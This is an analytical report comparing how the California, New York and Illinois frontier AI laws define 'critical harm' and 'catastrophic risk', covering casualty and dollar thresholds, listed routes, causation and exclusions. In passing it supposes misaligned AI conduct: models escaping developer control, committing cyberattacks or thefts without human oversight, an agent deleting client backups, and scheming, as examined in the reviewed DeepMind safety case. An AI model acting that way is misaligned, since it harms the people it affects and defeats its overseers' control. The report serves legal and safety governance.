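# Critical harm and catastrophic risk in AI safety law: how statutes define the gravest harms

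## The laws that use the category and how their definitions are built

"Critical harm" and "catastrophic risk" are terms in American state law for the gravest harms an advanced AI system might cause, such as mass deaths from a biological weapon that a model helped design, or a billion dollars in losses from a cyberattack that a model carried out on its own. California legislators put "critical harm" into a bill in 2024, and California, New York and Illinois have since enacted laws built around "catastrophic risk". *Regulating the Frontier*, an October 2026 report from the American Enterprise Institute, groups those three states as the ones governing the most powerful models. More familiar complaints about AI, such as deepfakes and misinformation, fall outside the category.

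The laws concern frontier models, which are among the largest and most expensive general-purpose AI models. Developers build such a model by adjusting its weights, the numerical parameters that turn inputs into outputs, through a very large number of arithmetic operations. Legislators have used that number as a proxy for how capable and dangerous the finished model is. All of these texts set the threshold at 10^26 operations, though some add further tests.

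### What a definition does

A statutory definition has no effect until an operative section, one that orders, forbids or allows something, uses it. The list of definitions in California's current law, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces from the official text, begins with the words "For purposes of this chapter". A company does not break the law merely because its model poses a catastrophic risk under that list.

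One section of SB 53 forbids frontier developers to mislead the public about catastrophic risk from their models. A court applying it has to work through several definitions in order. The system must be a "foundation model", meaning one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. It must also have taken more than 10^26 operations to train, which makes it a frontier model and its maker a frontier developer. If the model meets both tests, the court then decides whether the statement was about a catastrophic risk. If the company misled people about discrimination by its model, or about a model trained with a tenth of that computing power, this section does not apply, and any remedy has to come from other law.

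Definitions also depend on one another. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", defined as a set of protocols for managing catastrophic risks, so the definition of catastrophic risk determines what the framework must cover. Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state. Two of the four kinds of incident refer to catastrophic risk. The other two, stolen or altered model weights and loss of control over a model, count if they lead to a death or bodily injury, with no minimum number of victims.

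### From SB 1047 to SB 315

The first bill in the sequence was the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), usually called SB 1047 and sponsored by Senator Scott Wiener. The Assembly passed it on August 28, 2024, and the Senate a day later. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing to train, along with costly fine-tuned versions of them. It would have required developers to write a safety protocol before training began, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm.

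Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected mainly to the use of cost and computing power to decide which models the state should regulate. He argued that a law confined to the largest models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also faulted the bill for ignoring where a system is deployed, whether it makes critical decisions and whether it handles sensitive data, and for lacking an empirical analysis of where AI capabilities were heading. He did not object to the definition of critical harm, and he agreed with Wiener on the need to act before a major catastrophe occurred.

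After the veto, Newsom convened a working group on frontier models, which issued its final report in June 2025. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, aimed to implement the group's recommendations. The *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025) describes the bill as much narrower than SB 1047 and records how legislators narrowed it again in its last weeks in response to opposition. They merged a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into "catastrophic risk" and added exemptions for information already public, lawful federal activity and losses in equity value. They also raised the annual revenue threshold for a "large" developer from $100 million to $500 million, dropped independent audits, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect in January 2026.

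SB 53 still uses a threshold of 10^26 operations, which is a little odd given that Newsom criticised this kind of threshold in his veto message. Its revenue test also limits the heavier duties to the richest companies. The duties themselves changed far more, since SB 53 mostly requires developers to disclose information, whereas SB 1047 would have forbidden some releases outright. Legislators partly conceded Newsom's point about small models in the act's findings, which acknowledge that models from smaller companies may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that more legislation may then be needed. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) gave the current example of the latest models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which fell below the threshold although US government testing indicated that they were far easier to hijack than comparable American models.

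From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". These recommendations could lead to changes in which companies and models the law covers. The required review does not include the definition of "catastrophic risk", which will stay the same unless legislators take it up themselves.

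New York's legislature passed its own bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, on June 12, 2025. The original text, in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), was closer to SB 1047. It used the term "critical harm", kept a $100 million cost test, and barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of such harm. It also covered models that a developer had trained on a frontier model's output, a technique called distillation, if the computing cost more than $5 million.

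Governor Kathy Hochul signed this text on December 19, 2025, after securing an agreement to replace it. New York governors do this through chapter amendments, in which the governor agrees to sign a bill that she might otherwise veto, on condition that lawmakers promptly revise it (Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*). Hochul explained in her approval memorandum that she wanted changes because the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". Her remedy was a duty to publish safety frameworks with standardised criteria and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) notes that, according to the memorandum, large developers may also describe the limits of what they know about incidents involving models that unaffiliated third parties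 have modified.

Her complaint was about the obligations, and the passages that the two law firms quote or summarise do not single out the definition of critical harm. Others found vagueness near that definition. In *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI*, the Reason Foundation objected that legislators had not specified what made a risk "unreasonable", which left the attorney general to decide. The replacement is more specific about some things, notably which crimes count when a model acts alone, but "foreseeable and material", which replaced "unreasonable", is arguably no more exact.

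New York probably changed its definition more to align with California than to make it more precise. City & State New York (2025) reported that Hochul had opened negotiations with a near-verbatim copy of SB 53. Legislators kept some stricter terms, including the 72-hour deadline, compared with 15 days in California. They accepted lower maximum penalties, which fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), the sponsors presented the signing as a win over heavy lobbying by technology firms, but Berman and Oberfield thought the amendments had considerably reduced the bill's reach.

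The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* repeals the original article and replaces it with a new one, effective January 1, 2027. Hochul signed it on March 27, 2026, according to a law firm's briefing, Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The original was to take effect on the ninetieth day after it was signed. By a simple count that was March 19, so the "critical harm" version was nominally in force for about a week.

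Illinois was the third state to pass such a law. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Capitol News Illinois quoted him as saying that the state acted because Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass anything similar. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the requirements to publish a framework and undergo annual independent audits start a year later. Neither of the other states requires these audits.

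Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the Illinois definition of catastrophic risk "virtually identical" to California's and New York's. The definition in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* matches theirs word for word, apart from numbering, punctuation and how figures are written. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, counts bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as part of the same trend towards published safety frameworks. SB 3444, a separate Illinois bill of 2026, still uses the older term, "critical harm".

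### The five parts of a definition

Each of these definitions combines up to five elements. A severity threshold sets the number of casualties or amount of damage required. A list of routes specifies how the harm must come about. A causal link ties the harm to the model or its developer, and a likelihood standard sets how probable the harm must be. Exclusions remove some cases that would otherwise qualify.

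Suppose a frontier model gives a group expert help in making a nerve agent. Under the three enacted laws, the risk is catastrophic only if it meets every element of the definition. The release must be capable of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also come about by one of the listed routes, which include expert-level help with a chemical weapon. The developer's own activity, here its deployment of the model, must contribute materially to the casualties, and the danger must be foreseeable and material. The definition excludes risk from information that the group could have found in much the same form on a public website.

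| Part | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Original RAISE Act (signed 2025, replaced 2026) | SB 53, amended RAISE Act, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term | Critical harm | Critical harm | Catastrophic risk |
| Severity threshold | "Mass casualties", with no number; for some routes, $500 million in damage is enough | 100 or more people dead or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damages | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident |
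| Routes | CBRN weapon; cyberattack on critical infrastructure; serious crime by a model under limited human oversight; other grave harms of comparable severity | CBRN weapon; serious crime by a model with no meaningful human intervention | Expert-level help with a CBRN weapon; cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft by a model with no meaningful human oversight; escape from the control of developer or user |
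| Causal link | Model caused or materially enabled the harm | Developer's use, storage or release of the model caused or materially enabled it; stricter test where another person inflicts the harm | Developer's activity will materially contribute to it |
| Likelihood | Not in the definition; the duties refer to "unreasonable risk" | Not in the definition; the duties refer to "unreasonable risk" | "Foreseeable and material risk" |
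| Exclusions | Information reasonably accessible elsewhere; combinations with other software where the model added nothing material; harms unconnected to the developer's own acts | No separate list | Information publicly accessible in similar form; lawful federal activity; combinations with other software where the model added nothing material |

CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear. California and New York also exclude declines in equity value from the property damage total, in provisions separate from the main definition.

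### From a harm to a risk

The row for likelihood shows the largest structural change. A critical harm is an event in which people die or property is destroyed. Legislators who wanted to regulate before the event had to attach a probability to the term each time they used it, and both SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act did so by referring to an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. The newer laws include the probability in the term itself by defining catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of deaths and damage. A model can therefore pose a catastrophic risk on the day of its release, and for years afterward, without anyone being harmed.

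SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of a harm, which makes some of its later provisions awkward to read. The original RAISE Act could describe a reportable disaster as a known incidence of critical harm. SB 53 has no term for the disaster itself, so it uses "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". A framework under SB 53 must also explain how the developer identifies capabilities that "could pose" a catastrophic risk, which means a possible foreseeable and material risk of a harm. One kind of reportable incident requires "materially increased catastrophic risk", but it isn't obvious how to measure an increase in something that, by definition, exists only once a risk is already material. A regulator would presumably read the phrase loosely, as an increase in the underlying danger.

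The term "catastrophic risk" suits the newer laws' requirements, because a developer can assess a risk, publish a summary of the assessment and send the state an update every three months. SB 53 requires large developers to do all three. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act used "critical harm" to set the point past which a developer could not release a model. These pairings come more from drafting history than from logic, since a legislature could just as well require disclosures about critical harm or ban models that pose a catastrophic risk. Under the versions that governors have signed and that remain law, a developer that finds a catastrophic risk must describe it honestly and, if it is a large developer, follow its published framework, but the finding does not by itself bar release.

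## How many casualties and how much damage are enough

The severity threshold now in force is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property losses. Legislators in two states took about a year to settle on those numbers and left very little explanation of why they chose them.

### From "mass casualties" to more than 50 people

California's SB 1047 used the phrase "mass casualties" three times in its definition of critical harm, but never defined it or gave a number. Casualties ordinarily include the injured as well as the dead. Emergency doctors call something a mass casualty incident when it overwhelms nearby ambulances and hospitals, which a bus crash can do in a rural county. A developer reading the bill could reasonably have guessed that the threshold was a dozen victims or several hundred.

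The bill set an exact damage threshold of $500 million, but applied it only to cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and to serious crimes by a model under limited human oversight. CBRN weapons counted only if they caused mass casualties. A radiological device that made a business district unusable for years without hurting anyone would not have qualified under the CBRN item, even if the owners lost billions of dollars, though the bill's open-ended clause might have covered it.

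New York's original RAISE Act set its threshold at the death or serious injury of "one hundred or more people" or at least $1 billion in damages, and applied both figures to every route to harm it covered. The July 8, 2025, draft of California's SB 53 had almost the same threshold, at more than 100 people or more than $1 billion. Exactly 100 victims would have met the casualty threshold in New York's bill but not in California's.

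The casualty threshold in California's bill then fell from 100 to 50. The change appears in a marked-up text in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a July 16 hearing. The committee approved the amended bill 9–0 that day, as Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) reported. The new version was printed on July 17, according to the bill history in PolicyRisk's *California SB 53* (2025).

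The committee gave no reason for lowering the casualty threshold from 100 to 50. Its analysis explains why Senator Wiener had agreed to add capability thresholds, a revenue test, faster reporting of emergencies, independent audits and tiered penalties. The new casualty figure appears only in the marked-up text, after a sentence about "clarifying, technical, and cleanup amendments", although halving the threshold is a substantive change. A few pages earlier, the committee had described the old figure as a "high threshold" that would capture "only the most dire situations".

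The lower casualty number may have been meant to make the bill stricter, as most of the other changes in that round did (the revenue test, which spared start-ups, was an exception). The September amendments loosened the bill but kept the casualty figure of 50. They were so extensive that Assembly rules sent the bill back to the committee for another hearing, as chair Rebecca Bauer-Kahan explained in a transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). In its analysis for that second hearing, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed more than a dozen concessions, and the casualty number was not among them.

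Two other guides for legislators also give no reason for the threshold: the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), which covers the September 2 draft, and the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), which covers the final one. Both shorten the threshold to "more than 50 deaths", as the committee did in September. This is wrong because 51 serious injuries and no deaths would be enough under the actual text. A legislator who relied on the summaries would have thought the bill covered fewer disasters than it does.

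New York and Illinois copied California's definition, so the casualty threshold in all three enacted laws comes from one committee amendment that nobody explained in the bill analyses.

The table applies the three versions to some invented disasters. It assumes that each one satisfies every other part of the definition.

| Disaster | SB 1047 | Original RAISE Act | SB 53 and the laws modelled on it |
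|---|---|---|---|
| Nerve agent kills 48 people and seriously injures 5 | Probably, as "mass casualties" | No | Yes |
| Nerve agent kills exactly 50 people and injures nobody | Probably | No | No |
| Model attacks a power grid: nobody hurt, $700 million in damage | Yes | No | No |
| Model attacks a chemical plant: 40 dead, $900 million in damage | Yes | No | No |
| Radiological weapon: nobody hurt, $5 billion in property lost | Not under the weapons item | Yes | Yes |

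In the first case, the 48 deaths and 5 serious injuries total 53, enough to meet the current test but far short of New York's original one. The laws count a death and a serious injury equally, so an incident that badly breaks the legs of 51 people may qualify, while one that kills 50 and injures nobody else does not. The laws also count casualties and monetary damage separately. The attack on the chemical plant falls just short of both thresholds under SB 53 and doesn't qualify, because no rule lets a court combine the two.

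The two thresholds imply a dollar value for each casualty. Treating 50 casualties as equal to $1 billion in losses values each casualty at $20 million, compared with $10 million under the original RAISE Act. American regulators usually value preventing one death at somewhat more than $10 million, so neither figure is unreasonable, although the comparison is loose because the laws also count injuries. The bill analyses don't calculate a value per casualty, and the $20 million figure is probably an unintended result of halving the casualty threshold without changing the dollar threshold.

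### Who counts as seriously injured

SB 53 does not define "serious injury". The text reproduced by AGORA also contains two similar terms that the law leaves undefined. Some types of critical safety incident require "bodily injury", and a developer must alert the authorities within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of "serious physical injury". SB 1047 had used another term, "great bodily injury", in its item on crimes by a model.

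A court would probably look first to criminal law, where legislators have defined several similar terms. Section 12022.7 of the California Penal Code, which lengthens prison sentences for attackers who inflict great bodily injury, defines it as "a significant or substantial physical injury". Section 243, on battery, is more helpful. It defines serious bodily injury as a serious impairment of physical condition, such as loss of consciousness, concussion, a broken bone, a wound that needs extensive stitching or serious disfigurement.

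The usual federal definition of "serious bodily injury" is harder to meet. It comes from section 1365 of title 18 of the United States Code, a law against tampering with consumer products, and other federal criminal statutes use it too. The injury must involve a substantial risk of death, extreme physical pain, protracted and obvious disfigurement, or the protracted loss or impairment of a limb, an organ or a mental faculty.

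The choice of injury definition could decide a case. Suppose a model gives someone expert help in making a toxic gas, and the release kills 3 people in a railway station and knocks 60 others unconscious, who all recover by the next morning. Under California's battery standard there are 63 casualties, and the event passes the threshold. Under the federal standard the 60 count only if they were in extreme pain or at substantial risk of dying, so the total could be as low as 3. Neither definition binds a court interpreting SB 53, because each applies only to its own part of the criminal law. Judges in New York and Illinois would start from their own states' criminal codes and might reach different totals from identical wording.

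Serious injury could arguably include psychological injury too. Legislators wrote "bodily" and "physical" in other parts of SB 53 but left both words out of the definition of catastrophic risk. A lawyer for the state could argue that they omitted the words deliberately, and that 51 people with severe and lasting psychiatric illness are seriously injured. It still seems more likely that the definition covers only physical injury, because it lists serious injury next to "death" and because the bill's summaries mentioned only deaths.

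The definition has no geographical limit, so 51 people hurt in another country are enough to meet the casualty threshold.

### Which losses count towards the billion

The July amendments also changed the money test in SB 53. The bill had used nearly the same phrase as the original RAISE Act, which refers to "damages to rights in money or property" in the text that AGORA reproduces. The committee replaced that phrase with "damage to, or loss of, property", and the amendments defined property to include both tangible and intangible property.

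The older phrase refers to legal entitlements. A person can damage someone's right to a thing without touching the thing, for instance by corrupting a land registry so that owners can no longer prove what they own. The newer phrase refers to the property itself, and the addition of "loss" makes it fit theft better, since a thief who empties a bank account deprives the owner of the money without damaging it. Theft is one of the crimes on SB 53's list, so a test that mentioned only damage would have invited needless argument over whether stolen property counted.

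Intangible property means assets with no physical form, such as bank balances, cryptocurrency, patents, copyrights and trade secrets. Because the new wording includes them, it would probably give the same total as the old wording in most cases. But intangible property can be hard to value. If a model steals a drug company's secret formula, the company still has the formula and has lost only its exclusive use of it. Accountants might value that loss at anywhere from $100 million to $3 billion, and SB 53 prescribes no method for calculating it.

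A larger gap concerns losses that may not count as property losses, such as missed sales, unpaid wages, hospital bills and the cost of an emergency response. SB 1047 required only $500 million "of damage", which could cover many of these. SB 53 doubled the threshold to $1 billion and limited it to damage to, or loss of, property.

On July 19, 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers around the world, and losses in the United Kingdom alone came to an estimated $2 billion or more, according to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). AI did not cause that outage, but if a model acting alone had caused a similar one through a cyberattack, destroyed data and ruined equipment would count as property damage. Cancelled flights and idle staff probably would not, and most of the computers would work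 again after a repair. The event might therefore fall short of the threshold despite billions of dollars in losses.

California's exclusion for lost equity value matters because equity (ownership of a company, usually in the form of shares) is intangible property. Without the exclusion, a drop in share prices could have met the test. A company worth $500 billion loses $1 billion in value when its share price falls by 0.2%, which can happen within minutes of a report that hackers have broken in.

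The exclusion covers a loss of value, so it is less clear whether it applies if a model transfers shares out of people's brokerage accounts. Those owners have lost the shares themselves, so there is a good argument that the theft counts as damage. It is harder to say whether a crash in the price of bonds or of a cryptocurrency counts. Neither is equity, and a court could reason that legislators who excluded only equity meant other price drops to count. Or it could hold that a fall in market price is never "damage", in which case the exclusion was only a precaution.

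SB 1047 would have raised its dollar amounts, including the $500 million damage threshold, every year from 2026 in line with California's consumer price index, rounded to the nearest $100. SB 53 has no such provision for its $1 billion threshold. At 3% annual inflation, $1 billion in ten years would buy what about $744 million buys today, and in 24 years roughly half what it buys now. Unless legislators amend SB 53, it will gradually extend to smaller disasters, though inflation does not affect its casualty threshold.

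### One theft or four hundred

All the casualties or losses must arise from "a single incident", but SB 53 does not define "incident". Suppose a criminal tells an AI agent, a model that can carry out long tasks by itself, to steal as much as it can, and the agent takes $3 million from each of 400 firms. The total loss of $1.2 billion passes the $1 billion threshold only if the thefts count as one incident.

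This case fit earlier texts more easily. SB 1047 referred to "a cyberattack or series of cyberattacks", and neither its item on crimes by a model nor the original RAISE Act had a single-incident rule. In July 2025, SB 53 covered harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", and 400 thefts on one person's instructions are plainly a scheme. The September 5 draft no longer included the words "scheme, or course of conduct". The committee reported that legislators had been "narrowing and refining various definitions" but did not discuss this deletion.

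Courts often treat a deletion of this kind as deliberate, and a developer's lawyers would certainly point to it. They would add that there are 400 victims, and perhaps 400 break-ins on different days. The state could answer that the definition concerns an incident in which a model engages in "conduct", a word that can cover weeks of activity, and that courts must construe the act liberally to serve its purposes. A report to the legislature would also look rather strange if it described one criminal operation as 400 unrelated events.

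The facts would probably matter more than either argument. If the agent exploited one flaw in payroll software that all the firms used and emptied the accounts over a weekend, most people would call that one incident. If it worked for eight months and found a different way into each firm, the case for counting 400 incidents would be much stronger. Running 400 copies of the agent at once, each assigned to one firm, would fall somewhere in between.

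Insurers and their customers have fought over the same question because many policies limit the payout for each "occurrence". After the attacks on the World Trade Center in 2001, the leaseholder argued that two planes hitting two towers made two occurrences, each insured for about $3.5 billion. Juries in 2004 gave different answers for different insurers, largely because only some of the insurance forms defined the word. SB 53 does not define its equivalent term.

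Treating harms with a common cause as one incident seems to fit the statute best, because the definition concerns what a model does, separately from the number of victims. The release of a pathogen would then be one incident even if people kept falling ill for months, but harm that builds up from unconnected events would still be left out. If 60 strangers each got a model's expert help with a chemical weapon and each killed one person, the total deaths would exceed 50, but no single incident would come near the threshold.

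### What fixed numbers offer and what they miss

The main argument for a number is notice. A company that faces penalties should be able to find out beforehand what the law covers, and "more than 50 people" is much clearer than "mass casualties". A number also prevents officials from deciding after an accident that 12 victims count as mass casualties. It is therefore a little surprising that SB 1047 would have used the vaguest of these thresholds to ban the release of some models, while the exact ones mostly govern what companies must publish.

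In September 2025, the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, complained that the bill's definition of catastrophic risk lacked "clear and objective thresholds", according to the California Legislature's floor analysis. The bill already had figures for both casualties and damage by then. The association objected to the wording on likelihood and to "highly abstract" dangers such as a model escaping human control, and a casualty count cannot make either of these exact.

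A casualty threshold also adds only limited precision to a definition of risk, because a developer has to forecast the harm before a release. Nobody can say whether a model's help with a pathogen would lead to 45 casualties or 60. Estimates for such events can span several orders of magnitude, so most scenarios that pass 50 would also pass 100. The exact figure matters more after a disaster, when investigators can count the casualties and the company must decide whether it has to report.

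Critics have also asked where such figures come from. Kasirzadeh (2024) put the question to AI companies in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, a year before SB 53 became law. She focused mainly on the first version of Anthropic's voluntary safety policy, which gave "thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars" as examples of catastrophe. She argued that the choice between, say, 10,000 and 100,000 deaths needs a justification, which Anthropic had not given, and raises the question of who has the authority to put a value on human life. She also warned that a company could argue for a higher threshold to place its own system in a lower risk class.

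Part of this criticism also applies to the statutes. California's threshold of 50 casualties has no more published justification than Anthropic's threshold of thousands had. Companies have less room to choose convenient thresholds under a statute, because it sets one number for everybody, but a developer can still skew its estimates or argue that a loss consists of many small incidents. Kasirzadeh proposed that international working groups of researchers, ethicists, economists and policymakers justify the figures and decide how often to review them. California reviews some of its definitions every year, but not its definition of catastrophic risk.

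Any threshold is somewhat arbitrary because it separates nearly identical disasters, and a good reason for choosing 50 would not change that. But without an explanation, the number is harder to debate later. If legislators had written that 50 casualties was, for example, the point at which a state needs federal help, someone could check whether that is true and propose a better figure.

A more serious objection is that the two scales omit whole kinds of harm. Kasirzadeh asked how a definition of catastrophe could include social disruption or lasting environmental damage. Under SB 53, environmental damage counts only to the extent that it kills or injures people or damages property. The bill barely covers civic harm. In its July analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection discussed deepfakes in elections and chatbots that persuade people better than humans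 do, and warned that such exploitation at scale "could undermine democratic institutions". But a model that undermined those institutions without killing or injuring anyone or damaging property would pose no catastrophic risk under the bill the committee was recommending. Widespread psychological harm is harder still to cover, because it usually comes from thousands of separate conversations.

Wiener argues that other laws should deal with other harms. In an interview, *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers*, he named algorithmic discrimination, job loss, deepfakes and scams as the subjects of separate bills, and said that SB 53 "was never intended to cover the field". This is a fair defence of a narrow law, but it is less convincing for harms that no other bill covers, or for physical disasters that fall below the bill's thresholds.

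One complaint about the act's whistleblower protections is that they leave out those smaller disasters. San Francisco Public Press reported in *California's new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections* that employees get protection only if a safety problem has already injured or killed someone, or threatens more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage. That somewhat overstates the restriction, since the act also protects certain safety staff who report violations of its publication and reporting rules. But the act's special protection does not apply if one of them expects an accident that would kill 30 people and the company has followed those rules.

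### Reviewers who had to supply their own number

An outside review of one company's safety claims shows how hard it is to work without any threshold. In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. Six outside reviewers examined the argument, working about a day a week for three months, and published their findings in April 2026 as *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*.

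The reviewers found that the safety case never defined "severe harm". In a related paper, DeepMind's researchers had described it as "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity". They included human extinction but not the crash of a self-driving car, because fatal crashes already happen regularly. They wrote that society should decide where the line falls between the two. The reviewers replied that, without a social consensus, the company had to state the scale of harm it claimed to rule out, because nobody can test a safety claim without knowing what it covers.

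The reviewers wrote their own definition of severe harm: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. They drew on New York's amended RAISE Act and a risk scale from the UK's National Protective Security Authority, which places 101 to 1,000 deaths and economic losses in the billions of pounds in its "severe" band. The two sources had roughly similar thresholds for financial losses but different ones for human harm, and the reviewers followed the British figures. An incident with 60 deaths is therefore large enough to be catastrophic under New York law but falls below the review's threshold for deaths. The review's $1 billion threshold is also easier to reach than New York's because it counts economic impact of any kind.

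The reviewers did not always apply their $1 billion threshold for severe harm. DeepMind had argued that a model would need exceptional stealth to cause severe harm, and the reviewers offered two counterexamples in which ordinary errors had been enough. One was the CrowdStrike outage, whose estimated cost in Britain alone is about twice the threshold. The other was a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012, which sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. That loss is less than half the threshold, so it was not a severe harm by the reviewers' definition, and only the CrowdStrike outage supports their objection to DeepMind's claim.

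## Which causes of disaster the lists cover

A disaster that meets the severity threshold counts only if it happens in one of the ways the statute lists. All the lists include crimes that a model commits largely by itself and harm from CBRN weapons. They differ in how much human involvement they allow. SB 1047 covered some cyberattacks that people carried out with a model's help, while SB 53 covers only cyberattacks that a model carries out on its own.

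### CBRN weapons

SB 1047, the original RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 3444 all refer to the "creation or use" of a CBRN weapon. That phrase describes only the harm, and the model's role is covered by a separate causation requirement. A model that materially enabled a nerve agent attack would meet that requirement even if its help was unsophisticated. SB 53's weapons provision applies only if the model provides "expert-level assistance in the creation or release" of the weapon.

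"Release" is narrower than "use". It fits a gas or a pathogen better than a nuclear bomb, though a court would probably read it to include detonation. The wording would be harder to apply to a model that helps thieves steal a finished weapon from a military stockpile, because theft is neither creation nor release. The older texts could have covered an attack that followed the theft.

The word "expert-level" matters more, and SB 53 does not define it. It could describe the content of the help, meaning information that normally only specialists have. It could also describe the quality, so that help with a routine step counts if a specialist could not have done it better, or the effect, meaning that a novice with the model does about as well as a specialist. A model that gives advanced virology information to someone who cannot use it meets the content test but fails the effect test. A model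 that talks an amateur through ordinary laboratory work might meet the effect test even though the content is not specialist knowledge.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said in its September 2025 analysis that each capability on the list would have required expert knowledge before frontier models existed. A search engine might lead someone to information about the deadliest pathogens, but a frontier model can combine that information and guide the user in making a new one. The analysis also described a classroom exercise at MIT in which students explored whether chatbots could help people without specialist training. Within an hour, the chatbots had suggested four potential pandemic pathogens, methods for synthesising them and DNA suppliers that might not screen orders. These answers appear to be expert-level, but the exercise did not measure whether a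 novice could have followed them.

The effect test probably fits the law's purpose best, because the danger depends on what people can do with the model's help. It is also the most expensive test to apply, since a developer would have to compare what novices can do with and without the model. The choice of test matters most for crude weapons. If a model helps someone make a toxic gas using school chemistry and the gas kills 60 people, SB 53 does not apply under a test based on the content of the help, because that content is not expert-level.

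Summaries can omit the "expert-level" restriction. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), for example, describes this cause of harm only as a model "aiding in the creation or release" of such weapons.

SB 53 also leaves out some expert-level help because it covers only general-purpose models. The committee cited researchers who in 2022 altered a drug-design system to reward toxicity. The system then generated 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents in six hours, but SB 53 would not cover it because it was a specialised tool.

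This is the only route in SB 53 that plainly covers a person who misuses a model while staying in charge of it.

### Cyberattacks

The final text of SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), covered cyberattacks on critical infrastructure if a model was "conducting, or providing precise instructions for conducting" them. It defined critical infrastructure as assets, systems and networks whose loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, public health or safety in the state.

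A June 2024 draft, in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), was broader and covered any cyberattack on critical infrastructure that a model caused or enabled, however general the model's help. The bill never defined "precise instructions", but the phrase presumably means steps someone could follow, such as working code that exploits a particular flaw, and not a general account of why hospital networks are vulnerable.

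SB 53 also started out broader. According to a summary by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the draft of July 8, 2025 listed the capacity to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". By September 5, legislators had dropped "or assist in" and moved cyberattacks into the same item as crimes, where the model must act with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The committee's September list of concessions to opponents includes the merger of two definitions but not the resulting narrower coverage of cyberattacks. In the same analysis, the committee still explained the danger partly by noting that a frontier model can write the code for a virus, which often means helping a human attacker.

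Grammatically, the oversight condition applies to cyberattacks as well as the named crimes, though a lawyer might argue that it applies only to the crimes. The condition describes the model's "conduct", which must be either a cyberattack or one of those crimes. Goodwin and the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, both read the condition as covering cyberattacks. The Center's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* summarises the item as "autonomous" cyberattack.

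SB 53 is wider than SB 1047 in one respect, because the target of a cyberattack need not be critical infrastructure. An autonomous attack on a car manufacturer counts if it does enough damage. The law doesn't define "cyberattack", so it is unclear whether some accidents count. Suppose an agent has permission to manage backups for thousands of companies and deletes them all while trying to free up storage. Most people would not call that an attack, since the agent didn't break in or mean any harm.

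The original RAISE Act had no separate item for cyberattacks. If a model hacked a network by itself, the attack could still qualify under the item on crimes, because New York's penal law makes computer tampering an offence.

| Text | Cyberattacks covered | Crimes covered | Limit on human involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, June 2024 draft | Any on critical infrastructure | Serious or violent felonies | For crimes, the model acts "autonomously" |
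| SB 1047, final text | On critical infrastructure, by a model or with its precise instructions | Those requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence | For crimes, "limited" oversight, intervention or supervision |
| Original RAISE Act | No separate item | Those requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence | No meaningful intervention |
| SB 53, July 2025 draft | Any that a model conducts or assists | Extortion, theft, and serious or violent felonies | For crimes, "limited" intervention |
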